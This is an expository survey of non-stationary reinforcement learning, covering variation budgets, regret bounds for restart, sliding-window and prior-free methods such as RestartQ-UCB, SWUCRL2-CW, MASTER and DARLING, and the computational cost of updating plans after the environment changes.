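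Here t runs from 1 to T − 1, h runs over the H steps of an episode, and ‖·‖₁ is the L1 distance. The total budget is Δ = Δ_r + Δ_p.

### What counts towards the budget

The sums compare each step of an episode with the same step of the next one. So the rules can change by any amount between steps within an episode, as long as they change the same way in every episode. The rush hour that Crites and Barto simulated followed the same traffic profile in every run, so it would use none of the budget.

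At each step, only the largest change over all states and actions counts. A change on one rarely used floor therefore uses as much of the budget as an equally large change on every floor at once.

The earlier assumptions are special cases of a variation budget. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a sudden change uses at most 1 unit of budget for rewards and 2 for transitions at each of the H steps, so N_T changes use at most 3H·N_T. If the rewards or transitions at each step drift by ε per episode, they use about εHT. This amount grows in proportion to T, as does the budget used in the coin game. Besbes and colleagues show that when the permitted change grows in proportion to T, the worst-case regret does too.

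A change and its later reversal both count toward the variation budget. Traffic that alternates between a morning and an evening pattern therefore uses more of the budget every day, even though a learner that treats the patterns as recurring hidden modes would have only two to learn.

A useful budget has to count changes in the rules themselves, because the rules can change while the best achievable reward stays the same. In the coin game, the best achievable reward is 1 in every round, so its total change is zero, but every algorithm has an expected regret of T/2. *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Ortner, Gajane and Auer, 2019) defines a measure of how much the best achievable reward changes during a single continuing run, and proves that it is at most Δ_r + DΔ_p. Here D is the diameter, the expected number of steps needed to travel between the two states that are hardest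 to connect, using the best policy for the trip. The paper suggests that its algorithm could use a limit on this measure in place of the budget, but the coin game shows that this can't work in general.

### Where the exponent 2/3 comes from

Suppose an agent restarts its learning algorithm D times at regular intervals, which divides T episodes into blocks of T/D. For simplicity, the calculation omits constants, logarithms and the dependence on S, A and H.

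Learning a fixed task for n episodes costs about √n in regret. Over D blocks, this adds up to

D · √(T/D) = √(DT).

The task also changes within blocks. If it changes by a total of Δ_d in block d, the agent's estimates can be wrong by about Δ_d, which costs about that much in each of the block's T/D episodes. The changes in all blocks add up to at most Δ, so outdated data cost at most about

(T/D) · Σ_d Δ_d ≤ TΔ/D.

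More restarts raise the first cost and lower the second. The two are equal when

D = T^(1/3) Δ^(2/3),

and the regret is then of order Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3).

With a million episodes and a budget of 10, the agent restarts 464 times, or once every 2,154 episodes, and its regret is about 21,500. If the budget is below 1/√T (0.001 in this example), the formula gives less than one restart, so the agent can treat the task as fixed.

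### Why no algorithm can do better in general

Besbes and colleagues prove that every algorithm for a bandit with A arms has worst-case regret of at least order (AΔ)^(1/3) T^(2/3). As in the piecewise lower bound, they divide the run into blocks that give no information about each other. In each block, one arm chosen at random has an average reward of ½ + ε and the others have ½.

If ε is about 1/√n, where n is the length of a block, the agent can't reliably find the good arm before the block ends, so it loses about ε in a large share of all rounds. The budget limits the number of blocks, because each new block may use ε of it. For a million rounds and a budget of 10, the worst case has about 464 blocks with ε ≈ 0.02. Hundreds of small changes are harder for the agent than ten large ones, because each small change arrives before the agent can reliably detect the previous one.

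This argument depends on noise. If rewards were noiseless, trying each arm once after a restart would be enough. Restarting D times would then add about AD to the regret instead of √(ADT), and balancing that against TΔ/D gives a regret of about √(AΔT). With two arms and the same T and Δ, the regret is about 4,500, compared with 27,100 when rewards are noisy.

*Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) studies the cases in between by adding a second budget, which limits the total variance of the rewards. For every permitted pair of budgets, it determines the best achievable regret to within one logarithmic factor. When the variance is lower, the agent needs fewer samples to estimate an arm's mean reward, but it still has to check arms that may have improved while it was choosing others.

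### What a stronger assumption is worth

The table compares different limits on change for a million episodes, again without constants and the dependence on S, A and H.

| Limit on change | Order of regret | Value |
|---|---|---|
| No change | √T | 1,000 |
| Ten sudden changes | √(N_T T) | 3,200 |
| Total change of at most 10 | Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) | 21,500 |
| Change of at most 0.001 per episode | ε^(1/3) T | 100,000 |
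| No limit (coin game) | T/2 | 500,000 |

Ten sudden changes of size 1 fit within a budget of 10, but the piecewise figure is almost seven times smaller than the budget figure. In general, for N_T changes of size 1, the budget figure is (T/N_T)^(1/6) times the piecewise figure, so the ratio grows slowly as the run gets longer.

An agent that restarts on a fixed schedule can't get this advantage, even if it knows there will be exactly ten changes. Its best restart interval is still about 2,154 episodes, and its regret is still about 21,500. The calculation is the same as for the scheduled restarts of Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, and Ortner and colleagues confirm that the two bounds have the same order for a given number of abrupt changes. To reach 3,200, the agent has to respond to changes when they happen.

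The budget bound is tighter when changes are numerous and small. With a total change of 10, it is tighter once there are more than 464 changes. If the task drifts a little in every episode, the piecewise bound is a million, which guarantees nothing, while the budget bound is still 21,500.

### Sliding windows

A restart discards all old data, even observations from the previous episode. An agent with a sliding window instead keeps the last W episodes and drops the oldest as each new one arrives. Its estimates have a sampling error of about 1/√W, which adds T/√W to the regret over the run. Each change affects the estimates for W episodes, so outdated data add about WΔ. The two terms are equal when W = (T/Δ)^(2/3), and the regret has the same order as before. The best window in the example is again 2,154 episodes.

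The agent never has to start from nothing, but it must store every observation in the window. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for web agents that learn skills while websites change, includes a regret bound of this type. For problems of fixed size, regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes if the total change also grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The bound assumes that the window is chosen with knowledge of the total change.

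Windows work well in bandits because an arm's average reward over a window can't differ from its current average by more than the change within that window. Problems with states are harder. *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2020) shows that windowed data can make states look nearly unreachable from each other, even when travelling between them has always been easy.

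Suppose an elevator serves two floors and has two buttons on each. One button always moves the car to the other floor and the other keeps it where it is, but an electrician occasionally swaps the wiring. The agent can always change floors in one step by pressing the right button. Now suppose it makes 4,000 decisions, and the electrician swaps the wiring after every thousand:

1. On the first floor, the agent presses button A 1,000 times and stays there. After the swap, its next press of A takes it to the second floor.
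2. It presses the second floor's button B, which now keeps it there, until the next swap.
3. It switches to the second floor's button A, which has just become the one that does nothing. After 1,000 more presses, another swap makes this button work, and the agent returns to the first floor.
4. It presses the first floor's button B, which does nothing, until the end.

On each floor, the agent has pressed button A 1,001 times and moved once, and pressed button B 999 times without moving. In a model fitted to these data, changing floors takes 1,001 steps on average. The data for each button come mostly from periods when it did nothing, so the fitted model combines rules that never applied at the same time.

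### Confidence widening

Many learning algorithms, including UCRL2, plan with the most favourable model in the confidence region, which is the set of models that fit the data. In a continuing run, the standard regret bounds grow with the diameter, so they can become useless if every model in the confidence region has a large diameter.

Cheung and colleagues prevent this by making the region larger. Their algorithm, SWUCRL2-CW, allows each transition distribution to differ from the windowed estimate by up to the usual sampling error plus an extra η in L1 distance. The planner can then set any button's probability of moving the car at least η/2 above the estimate.

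Widening has a cost, because the planner can be too hopeful by about η at every step, which adds about ηT to the regret. In return, it makes failures rare. Apart from sampling error, the current rules can fall outside the widened region only if the transitions have changed by more than η within the window. The budget allows this about Δ/η times, and each occasion affects about W steps. Together with the sampling error, the regret is of order

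ηT + ΔW/η + T/√W.

The three terms are equal when W = √(T/Δ) and η = (Δ/T)^(1/4), which gives regret of order Δ^(1/4) T^(3/4). Here T counts steps, because a continuing run has no episodes. For a million steps and a budget of 10, this expression is about 56,200 instead of 21,500.

Ortner and colleagues reach the order Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) in a continuing run by using scheduled restarts. Like SWUCRL2-CW, their algorithm widens the confidence region, but by the exact amount that the task changes in each phase between restarts. This keeps the true rules inside the region with high probability, but the algorithm needs to receive each phase's amount of change in advance. SWUCRL2-CW needs only the total for the whole run.

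Neither guarantee is very informative for runs of ordinary length. The full bound of Ortner and colleagues is 74 times Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3), multiplied by the diameter, the number of states and a term containing the number of actions and logarithmic factors. For the two-floor elevator with a budget of 10 and a 5% chance of failure, this bound exceeds the total possible reward until about 150 billion steps have passed.

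The danger that widening addresses also arises only in very long runs. For a million steps and a transition budget of 10, the formulas of Cheung and colleagues give a window of about 2,000 steps and an η of about 0.15. With about 500 presses of each button in the window, the ordinary sampling allowance is already about 0.76, so even without widening the planner could plan as if changing floors took only two or three steps.

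According to *Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2019), a longer version of the same work, widening is unnecessary if for every pair of states there is an action that, throughout the run, has at least a fixed probability of moving directly from the first to the second. The two-floor elevator fails this condition because neither button works all the time. Some inventory problems satisfy it under a mild condition on demand. According to the same version, measuring the budget with another common distance would change only how the regret depends on S and A.

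### RestartQ-UCB

Episodes make the problem easier, because the agent returns to a starting state every H steps. *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* presents RestartQ-UCB, a version of Q-learning with scheduled restarts. It stores action values but no model of the transitions, and works as follows:

1. It divides the run into D blocks of equal length. At the start of each block, it sets every action value at step h to H − h + 1, the largest reward still possible.
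2. At each step, it takes the action with the highest value.
3. It groups the visits to each combination of state, action and step into stages. The first stage has H visits, and each later one is longer by a factor of about 1 + 1/H.
4. At the end of a stage, it averages the rewards and next-state values from that stage alone and adds a bonus. The action value becomes this number if it is lower than the old value.

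The bonus has two parts. One covers sampling error and shrinks as stages get longer. The other covers change within the block and is twice

b_Δ = Δ_r^(d) + H·Δ_p^(d),

where the superscript marks the part of each budget that falls in block d. The proof in the paper shows that no optimal action value can change by more than b_Δ within a block. With this second bonus, the agent's values stay above the true optimal values, so it keeps trying actions that might be good.

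The algorithm can omit the second bonus, which would require knowing how much change each block contains. This bonus adds the same amount to every action's value, so removing it should not affect which action looks best. Without it, the values may fall below the optimal ones by up to 2(H − h + 1)·b_Δ, but the order of the regret stays the same. The agent still needs the total budget to choose D.

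A refined version uses the variance of the observations and a reference estimate of each state's value to reduce sampling error. Converted from total steps to episodes, its regret is at most of the order

(SAΔ)^(1/3) H^(5/3) T^(2/3),

up to logarithmic factors. The paper also proves a lower bound of (SAΔ)^(1/3) H^(4/3) T^(2/3), using a sequence of hard problems that change abruptly, much like the piecewise lower bound. The two differ only by a factor of H^(1/3).

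The paper conjectures that the lower bound can be raised, but a rough calculation suggests that the upper bound may be the loose one. The upper bound's proof allows change to add as much as about H·b_Δ to the regret per episode, because the error builds up over the H steps. But optimal values change by at most b_Δ within a block. If change added only that much regret per episode, balancing it against the regret from learning would give H^(4/3), the same as the lower bound.

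For moderate problems, the theory is of little use for predicting actual rewards. With S = 10, A = 4, H = 10, a million episodes and a budget of 10, the refined regret bound is about 3.4 million out of a possible 10 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. But the refined algorithm fixes its reference value for a state only after more than SAH⁶, or 40 million, visits to that state at the same step, and a block of about 3,400 episodes is too short for that. The simpler version doesn't have this requirement, but its bound is about 15.9 million, which is more than the agent could lose.

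In simulations on a combination lock whose rules change abruptly, RestartQ-UCB earned 1.36 times as much reward as the same algorithm without restarts, and 2.52 times as much as a restarting algorithm that explored by choosing random actions. RestartQ-UCB also slightly outperformed LSVI-UCB-Restart, a method for linear problems, using 0.18% of the computing time.

The paper also applies the algorithm to a shop that sells a series of related products, such as successive models of a phone. Each product is one episode, and the budget limits how much demand differs between consecutive products. When the shop sells out, it can't see how many more customers would have bought the product, so it doesn't know the cost of its lost sales. The paper therefore adds the cost of one lost sale to the reward for each unit of demand. This cancels the unseen part, so the shop can calculate the new reward from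 its actual sales. The ranking of orders stays the same because demand doesn't depend on what the shop orders.

### Restarting less wastefully

RestartQ-UCB discards everything it has learned at fixed times, whether or not the task has changed. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues, 2025) proposes three alternatives.

A partial restart keeps the learned action values and raises each by the most that the optimal value could have changed, which is at most

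Δ_r + ½ Δ_p · (largest optimal action value at a later step).

A partial restart preserves the most information when rewards are rare, because learned values are then far below the maximum. It assumes that the agent knows both budgets and that no learned value has fallen below the lowest optimal value during the block. If episodes have five steps, no value can exceed 5, so a reward budget of 5 or more makes a partial restart no better than a full one.

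An adaptive restart depends on recent rewards. The agent records how much it earned while first learning the task, r_L, and uses the length of that period as a window. It also tracks the most it has earned in any window, r_B, and what it earned in the latest one, r_C. If n windows remain, it restarts when

n · r_C < r_L + (n − 1) · r_B.

The right-hand side is the expected reward from spending one window learning and the rest performing at the best level so far. Suppose r_L = 20 and r_B = 100. The agent restarts if r_C falls below 92 with ten windows left, but only if it falls below 60 with two left, because there is less time to make up for the reward lost while learning.

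This rule requires knowing the length of the run. It also can't detect an improvement in an action the agent no longer takes. If the task has become permanently less rewarding, the rule may trigger a restart even though a higher reward is no longer possible. Nonaka and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive restarts can do worse than scheduled ones in some problems, and suggest combining the two.

A selective restart adjusts only some action values. When the agent revisits a state and action, it compares its new estimate with its previous one. If the difference is within what the budgets allow, the agent shifts the values along the path that led there in the same direction as the estimate changed. Nonaka and colleagues describe the size of this shift as heuristic, and no regret bound supports it.

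These methods were tested on randomly generated problems and on a combination lock, with five runs of each. Combining adaptive and partial restarts reduced dynamic regret by 74% on the random problems and by 45% on the lock with abrupt changes, compared with RestartQ-UCB. On the same lock, selective restarts reduced it by 91%.

The selective restarts were added to a different learning algorithm, RandomizedQ, so the 91% doesn't measure their effect alone. The comparison doesn't show how RandomizedQ would have done with ordinary restarts. The combined method's advantage also weakened over time, as regret started to build up after thousands of episodes.

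The tests of RestartQ-UCB also departed from its theory. Its sampling bonus depends on log(2/δ), where δ is meant to be a small probability of failure. Nonaka and colleagues found that δ = 2 worked best, which makes the logarithm and the whole bonus zero. The agent explored only because each restart reset its value estimates to high numbers. The results are evidence that the new restarts help in practice, but the regret bound does not apply to any of the algorithms tested.

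### Large and continuous problems

All these bounds grow with the number of states, so they are too large to be useful for the ten-storey elevator. A useful bound requires different states to have something in common. In linear MDPs, the bound depends on the number of features, d, instead of S and A. Zhou, Chen and colleagues developed LSVI-UCB-Restart, whose regret is of order d^(4/3) Δ^(1/3) H² T^(2/3) after conversion to episodes. Domingues and colleagues instead assume that nearby states and actions behave similarly. Their method uses a kernel, a function that gives more weight to observations from similar situations. Its bound for finite problems has the same dependence on Δ and T.

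Li, Zhao and Zhou (2024), in *Near-Optimal Dynamic Regret for Adversarial Linear Mixture MDPs*, measure change in the comparator's behaviour instead of in the task. If every reward halves, the best policy stays the same, so this measure can be zero when the ordinary budget is large. It can also be large when the ordinary budget is small, because a tiny change in the task can reverse the order of two almost equally good actions.

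Their regret is of order

d√(H³T) + √( HT(H + P) ),

where P is the total change in how often the comparator visits each state, takes each action and moves to each next state. They prove a matching lower bound, up to logarithms. The smaller exponent of T belongs to an easier problem, though. Only the rewards change, and the agent sees the complete reward function after every episode, so it can't miss an improvement in an action it didn't take. The algorithm also requires expensive computation.

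Robots and vehicles have continuous states and actions. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Iten, Lee and colleagues, 2026) models their motion with Gaussian processes, which predict the next state and estimate the prediction's uncertainty. Each new observation nearby reduces this uncertainty, but the uncertainty never rises as observations get older. After the dynamics change, predictions can therefore be wrong even where the estimated uncertainty is low.

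They remedy this by clearing the data every p episodes or by keeping only the last p. Ignoring logarithms, and for models whose complexity grows only logarithmically with the data, their regret bound is

T/√p + p^(3/2) Δ,

where Δ now measures the total change in the function that determines the next state. Choosing p in proportion to √T gives (1 + Δ) T^(3/4). If the agent knows Δ, setting p to √(T/Δ) improves this to Δ^(1/4) T^(3/4), the same order as for SWUCRL2-CW.

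In the experiments, motors gradually lost power until they reached a fixed minimum, so the total change was limited however long the run lasted, as a budget requires. The experiments used neural networks instead of Gaussian processes, and the reset period or window was chosen by tuning. On several simulated robots, both kinds of forgetting led to much less regret than keeping all the data.

They also tested the resetting version on a real radio-controlled car that had to turn and park. At full power, the best way to park was to skid into place. From the fourteenth episode on, the car's maximum throttle fell until skidding no longer worked and it had to park normally. After 30 episodes, the agent that cleared its data could still park the car, but the agent that kept all its data could not.

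## When the amount of change is unknown, and what recomputing costs

The most important setting in a restart schedule or a sliding window is how much old data to keep. The formulas for this setting require the variation budget Δ, but a real elevator controller would rarely know in advance how much its traffic will change.

Suppose the agent guesses the budget and chooses its restart interval to suit the guess. The table shows the two losses from the earlier calculation, again without constants, for a million episodes and a true budget of 10.

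| Guessed budget | Episodes between restarts | Loss from relearning | Loss from outdated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46,416 | 4,600 | 464,000 |
| 10 (correct) | 2,154 | 21,500 | 21,500 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 1,000 |

Underestimating the amount of change is worse than overestimating it. Guessing too low by a factor of k multiplies the loss from outdated data by k^(2/3), while guessing too high by the same factor multiplies the loss from relearning by only k^(1/3). But a high guess leads to a large unnecessary loss if the task does not change. The agent in the last row would lose about 100,000 on a fixed task that it could have learned with a loss of about 1,000.

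The agent could also choose a window without guessing the amount of change, Δ. Cheung and colleagues show that their sliding-window algorithm, SWUCRL2-CW, then has a regret bound proportional to (Δ + 1) T^(3/4), where T is the number of steps, compared with (Δ + 1)^(1/4) T^(3/4) when the window is tuned to Δ. The untuned bound guarantees nothing once Δ reaches about T^(1/4), which is only about 32 for a million steps.

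### Letting a bandit algorithm choose

Cheung and colleagues avoid the guess with bandit-over-reinforcement-learning (BORL), a method that learns which window to use. BORL divides the run into blocks of equal length. At the start of each block, a bandit algorithm picks a window length and an amount of confidence widening from a fixed list. SWUCRL2-CW restarts with those settings, and the bandit algorithm receives the total reward over the block as feedback on its choice.

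In a continuing run, the state at the start of a block depends on what the agent did in earlier blocks. The bandit algorithm's choices therefore affect its environment, even if the task changes passively. Cheung and colleagues use EXP3.P, a bandit algorithm whose guarantee also covers this case. They prove that BORL has the same order of regret as SWUCRL2-CW with the correct budget.

A rough calculation shows that not knowing the budget adds regret. Suppose each block has n steps. The bandit algorithm makes T/n choices, each worth up to n in reward, so learning which settings work adds regret of about n√(T/n) = √(nT). Starting afresh in every block adds about T/√n. The two are equal when n is about √T, and both are then about T^(3/4). SWUCRL2-CW already has regret of that order, so the additions don't change the overall order. They would if the base algorithm's regret grew more slowly with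 T.

RestartQ-UCB, the Q-learning method with scheduled restarts, is such an algorithm. Its prior-free version, Double-Restart Q-UCB, has an outer level of restarts at which it can change how often the inner level restarts. According to Gerogiannis and colleagues, in their paper on DARLING, its regret for N_T sudden changes is of order

(SAN_T)^(1/3) H^(5/3) T^(2/3) + H^(3/2) T^(3/4).

With S = 10, A = 4, H = 10, ten changes and a million episodes, the first term is about 3.4 million and the second, which comes from not knowing the amount of change, is about 1.0 million. The second term is more noticeable if the task never changes, because it is still 1.0 million, while the regret from learning a fixed task should be only about √(SAH³T), or 200,000.

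### MASTER: copies at several time scales

*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) aims to remove this extra term. Its algorithm, MASTER, can be wrapped around many learning algorithms designed for fixed tasks. In each episode, the wrapped algorithm, or base learner, must output an optimistic estimate of the best achievable reward. If the task is fixed, this estimate must stay above the true optimum, and the average gap between the estimate and the reward earned must shrink at a known rate ρ(t), typically about 1/√t after t episodes.

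A change can break this guarantee in two ways. If the agent's rewards fall well below its estimates, the agent can see that something is wrong. But its estimates can also become too low, when a policy it has stopped using improves unseen. MASTER therefore keeps starting new copies of the base learner, which explore from the beginning and can discover the improvement. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1 per episode, it works as follows:

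1. It runs in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on episodes. One copy of the base learner covers the whole block.
2. For every shorter length 2^m, it divides a block of length 2^n into slots of that length. In each slot it schedules a new copy with probability ρ(2^n)/ρ(2^m).
3. In each episode, the shortest copy scheduled at that time chooses the actions and learns from the result. All longer copies pause.
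4. When a copy finishes, Test 1 checks whether its average reward was far above the lowest optimistic estimate so far in the block.
5. After every episode, Test 2 checks whether rewards since the start of the block have averaged far below the estimates.
6. If either test fires, MASTER discards everything and begins again with a block of one episode.

The probabilities in step 2 keep the new copies from adding much regret. A block of 2²⁰ (about a million) episodes has 1,024 slots of 1,024 episodes each. Each slot gets a copy with probability 1/32, so there are about 32 copies. Each has regret of about √1,024 = 32, for a total of about 1,000, which is the same as for a single copy that runs for the whole block. Copies of every other length also have a total regret of about 1,000, and there are only 21 lengths, so the overall total grows by at most a logarithmic factor.

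The delay in detecting an improvement is tolerable too. A copy that runs for 1,024 episodes can reveal an improvement of about 1/32, and such copies start about 32,768 episodes apart on average. Missing the improvement for that long loses about 1,000 units of reward, as before. Shorter copies start more often, so they detect larger improvements sooner.

Wei and Luo prove a dynamic regret of the order of the smaller of

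√((N_T + 1)T) and Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T,

leaving out logarithms and the size of the problem. MASTER needs to know neither N_T nor Δ. Scheduled restarts and fixed windows can't match the first rate, even when the agent knows N_T. In a continuing run, however, MASTER must know the largest diameter of any of the tasks. Otherwise it has to fall back on the bandit-over-reinforcement-learning method and its extra T^(3/4).

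### Tests that cannot fire

Wei and Luo did not run any experiments. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, examined the constants that the order of the regret leaves out. Test 1 fires only if a copy's average reward exceeds the optimistic estimate by at least

54 (log₂T + 1) ln(T/δ) ρ(n),

where n is the length of the copy, δ is the allowed probability of failure and ρ(n) is at least 1/√n. In a run of 50,000 episodes, this is at least 43, even for the longest possible copy and the most generous δ. Since rewards and estimates lie between 0 and 1, the difference can never exceed 1.

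Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that the run must last at least 1.24 billion rounds before the tests can work, but that figure comes from Test 1. Test 2's threshold is a third as high, so by the same formula Test 2 could detect a change after about 80 million rounds. Both figures assume the smallest ρ the theory allows. With the ρ that Wei and Luo propose for bandits, even a two-armed problem requires 143 billion rounds. The regret bound is no more useful in practice, because it exceeds the largest possible loss until T reaches about 4 × 10¹⁴.

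For full MDPs, ρ also grows with the numbers of states, actions and steps. In the DARLING paper, Gerogiannis and colleagues put the minimum for their simplest tabular experiments at 1.442 × 10¹⁹ episodes, which would take about 457,000 years at a million episodes per second. In any realistic run, then, MASTER never detects a change and only starts new copies at random. The 2024 paper compares its performance to that of an algorithm that restarts at random times. Lower thresholds would allow the tests to trigger, but the proof would no longer apply.

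### The disputed step in the proof

The DARLING paper also reports an error in the proof of MASTER's regret bound. The proof has to show that after a large improvement, a copy of a suitable length will soon start and set off Test 1. MASTER decides at random, with a set probability, whether each slot gets a copy. Wei and Luo count the slots until one gets a copy, and they use the original probability for every slot that begins while the block is still running.

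Gerogiannis and colleagues object that this condition changes the probability. A block ends early when a test fires, and copies make the tests fire, so a block that is still running is more likely to have had few copies scheduled. They conclude that the error could invalidate the bound and doubt that it is easy to fix.

The objection holds for the coins of earlier slots, but the count depends on the next slot's coin. Each slot has its own coin, and whether the block is still running when a slot begins depends only on what happened before it. Similarly, a gambler who plans to leave after her first win must have lost every toss so far if she is still at the table, but her next toss has the usual odds.

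The step does seem to have a smaller gap. The count starts in the first episode where the optimistic estimate is too low, but a copy starting in that episode can change the estimate, so the coin for that slot is not independent of the condition. Starting the count at the next slot would fix this and add at most one slot to the delay. If this is right, the step needs a minor correction and the bound can still hold. Wei and Luo do not appear to have published a reply or a correction.

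The practical criticism holds whether or not the proof is sound, because it follows from the thresholds. Even if the proof is sound, MASTER's bound for tabular problems is of order √(SAH⁵N_T T), which is H times the lower bound for piecewise stationary problems.

### Watching the rewards instead of the guarantee

MASTER checks for violations of a regret guarantee, which are hard to distinguish from ordinary learning. *DAL* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests for changes in the rewards themselves. It is a bandit counterpart of DARLING and works with any bandit algorithm that has low regret on fixed problems. It had lower regret than MASTER and the other competitors in every synthetic test, including those with gradual drift, and did best on nine real-world datasets.

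The experiments are better evidence for the detector than for the forced exploration. In the tests on linear bandits, the agent had 100 actions, ten of which served as probes. For a run of 50,000 rounds, the stated formula schedules a pass through the probes at the start, after each restart, and otherwise only about every 166,000 rounds. The experiments also monitored the actions that the base algorithm chose, and DAL must have detected most changes from those. This works when a change affects the actions in use, and in these tests each sudden change redrew the parameters of the whole reward function. The results are much weaker evidence that DAL can handle the harder case, in which only a neglected action improves.

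### What adapting must cost

Better detectors can't eliminate the reward lost by checking neglected actions. Zhang, whose variance budgets came up earlier, measures this loss in a problem without noise. One arm always gives a reward of ½. Each of the other n arms gives ½ − g, but one of them may rise to ½ + g at some point. The agent knows all this in advance, except whether the rise will happen, when, and in which arm.

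Each check of a poor arm adds g to the regret. If the agent accepts a total regret of r when nothing changes, it can make r/g checks, or r/(gn) per arm. Over T rounds, that is about one check of each arm every gnT/r rounds. An improvement can go unnoticed for about that long, adding g to the regret each round, or about g²nT/r in total. Zhang proves that, up to constant factors and limits at the extremes, no algorithm can do better.

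With two arms, g = ¼ and a million rounds, an agent that accepts a regret of 250 when nothing changes can make 1,000 checks, and it loses about 250 more before it notices an improvement. An agent that accepts a regret of 5 can make 20 checks, and it may lose about 12,500 more before it notices. No algorithm can keep its regret logarithmic when nothing changes and also keep it near √T after a single change.

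Zhang also proves that, on some problem, an agent that doesn't know the budget must have regret worse than the best rate for agents that do, by a factor of order (T/A)^(1/4), where A is the number of arms. Because the constant in the proof is small, the result only proves a disadvantage once T/A, the number of rounds per arm, exceeds about 268 million.

This is consistent with the prior-free bounds for MASTER and DARLING. In the worst case, learning a fixed but noisy task already incurs regret of about √T, so checking for changes can add the same amount without changing the order of the total. The extra regret from adapting becomes noticeable on easier problems, where an agent that knew the task was fixed would have far less than √T regret.

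Not knowing when the task changes adds much less regret if the agent doesn't have to explore to detect changes. In *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points*, Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026) study an agent that only has to track the average of a noisy series and sees every value regardless of what it predicts. The regret is the sum of its squared errors. For noise with variance about σ², they prove that their algorithm's regret is at most of order σ²(N_T + 1) log T, with constants that depend on the problem. No algorithm can do better than order σ²(N_T + 1) log(T/(N_T + 1)).

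An agent that knew every change-point would have almost the same regret. After t values in a segment, its average has an expected squared error of about σ²/t, and these errors add up to about σ² ln n over a segment of n values. Most of the unavoidable regret therefore comes from learning the new mean after each change.

Unlike DARLING's guarantee, this one does not require changes to be large or far apart, so it has to allow for missed changes and the mixed data they leave behind. Suppose the average wait for an elevator is 10 seconds one month and 20 the next, but the agent misses the change. The average wait then settles at 15. The average over the first two months is also 15, so a detector that compares new waits with that average would miss this change too. Gafni and colleagues call this endogenous confounding. Like DARLING's test, their algorithm tries every possible split of the data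 since its last restart. It restarts only after clear changes, since an error too small to detect also does little harm.

### How long it takes to update a plan

The discussion so far has been about lost reward, but even an agent that learns immediately and exactly what has changed still has to work out how to respond. In *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) ask how much computing time this takes. They start with a solved MDP and make the smallest possible change to its transitions, moving some probability from one next state to another for one action in one state. The algorithm then has to update its estimate of the optimal value from the starting state.

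They prove that, in the worst case, the average time per change is almost proportional to SAH, the number of combinations of state, action and step. When each action has only a few possible next states, this is about as long as solving the whole problem again. The result holds even if the algorithm only needs to tell whether the optimal value ever reaches H/4 or always stays at or below H/100.

The proof depends on an unproven assumption, the strong exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis is about satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that meet a list of conditions, each involving at most k variables. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. For a fixed k, better algorithms can reduce the exponent to a fraction of n. The hypothesis is that the smallest achievable fraction approaches 1 as k grows, so no fixed fraction below 1 is achievable for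 every k. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, which could not by itself rule out a faster algorithm for a problem that already has a fairly fast one.

A bus example illustrates the reduction. A traveller chooses among n bus routes that share a small set of stops. She gets off at a random stop on her route and earns a reward if the shop there is open. Different shops open on each of n days. The problem is to decide whether there is a day on which a single route serves every open shop, or whether each route serves only a tiny share of the open shops every day. Checking every route against every day takes about n² comparisons. Earlier work by Abboud, Rubinstein and Williams shows that, if the hypothesis is true, no method is substantially faster.

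An algorithm that could update values quickly would be such a method. The routes are actions, and opening or closing a shop changes where one action at one stop leads. The value from the starting state is highest when some route serves many open shops. One could therefore enter the first day's shops, read off the value, switch to the second day's shops, and so on. Each day requires few changes because there are few stops. The whole procedure makes only slightly more than n changes, but the question needs about n² steps to answer, so each change must take almost n steps on average.

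If a route has far more stops than there are open shops, say L times as many, even a traveller on the perfect route has only a 1/L chance of finding an open shop on each attempt. Papadimitriou and Peng therefore let her try L times, which raises her chance of success to at least 1 − (1 − 1/L)^L, or more than 63%. Success earns a reward of H/2, so the value is above H/4. When no route is good, the value stays below H/100 even with the repeated attempts.

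The opening hours can follow a list fixed in advance, so passive change doesn't make the problem easier.

### Why a small budget can still mean a lot of computing

A variation budget measures how much the rules change but doesn't account for how many decisions depend on them. Closing one shop uses at most 2 units of budget, a tiny amount compared with the almost 20 million units by which the transitions could change over a million ten-step episodes. Yet the closure can alter the value of every route that serves the shop, and any of the n routes may now be the best. An agent can therefore have low regret relative to the variation budget and still need to redo nearly all of its planning after a single change.

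Adding a new action takes much less computation. Papadimitriou and Peng give an algorithm whose average time per added action is of order H⁵/ε³, up to logarithmic factors, where ε is the permitted error in the value, regardless of the number of states. With H = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is about 100 million operations.

The difference is that a new action can only raise the optimal values, because the agent can ignore it. The algorithm draws about H³/ε² samples of where the new action leads, and passes a higher value back to earlier states only if it has risen by at least ε/(4H). No value can exceed H, so each can rise by that much at most 4H²/ε times. When existing actions change, values can go up and down indefinitely, so the number of updates has no such limit. The saving also depends on accepting an approximate answer. To keep the error within about 1/T over T additions, the time per addition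 must again be almost proportional to T in the worst case.

### What the worst case leaves open

The bus problem is designed so that every choice depends on the same few stops. In many problems, most changes matter less. Suppose an action becomes worse in a state where the best policy uses it in only one episode in a thousand. The optimal value falls by at most H/1,000, because keeping the old policy would lose no more than that. If the permitted error is larger, the old estimate is still good enough. An improvement to a rarely used action can have a larger effect, because the best policy may change to use it more often.

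The theorem also concerns algorithms that keep a value accurate enough through every change in the sequence. No program could compute such values even once for the ten-storey elevator, which has 3 × 10²² states. Practical controllers approximate them with functions that share information between similar states, so one adjustment can correct many values. Papadimitriou and Peng conjecture that a similar result holds for this kind of approximation, but they leave the question open. They suggest that agents explore further after each change and start from scratch when this stops helping.

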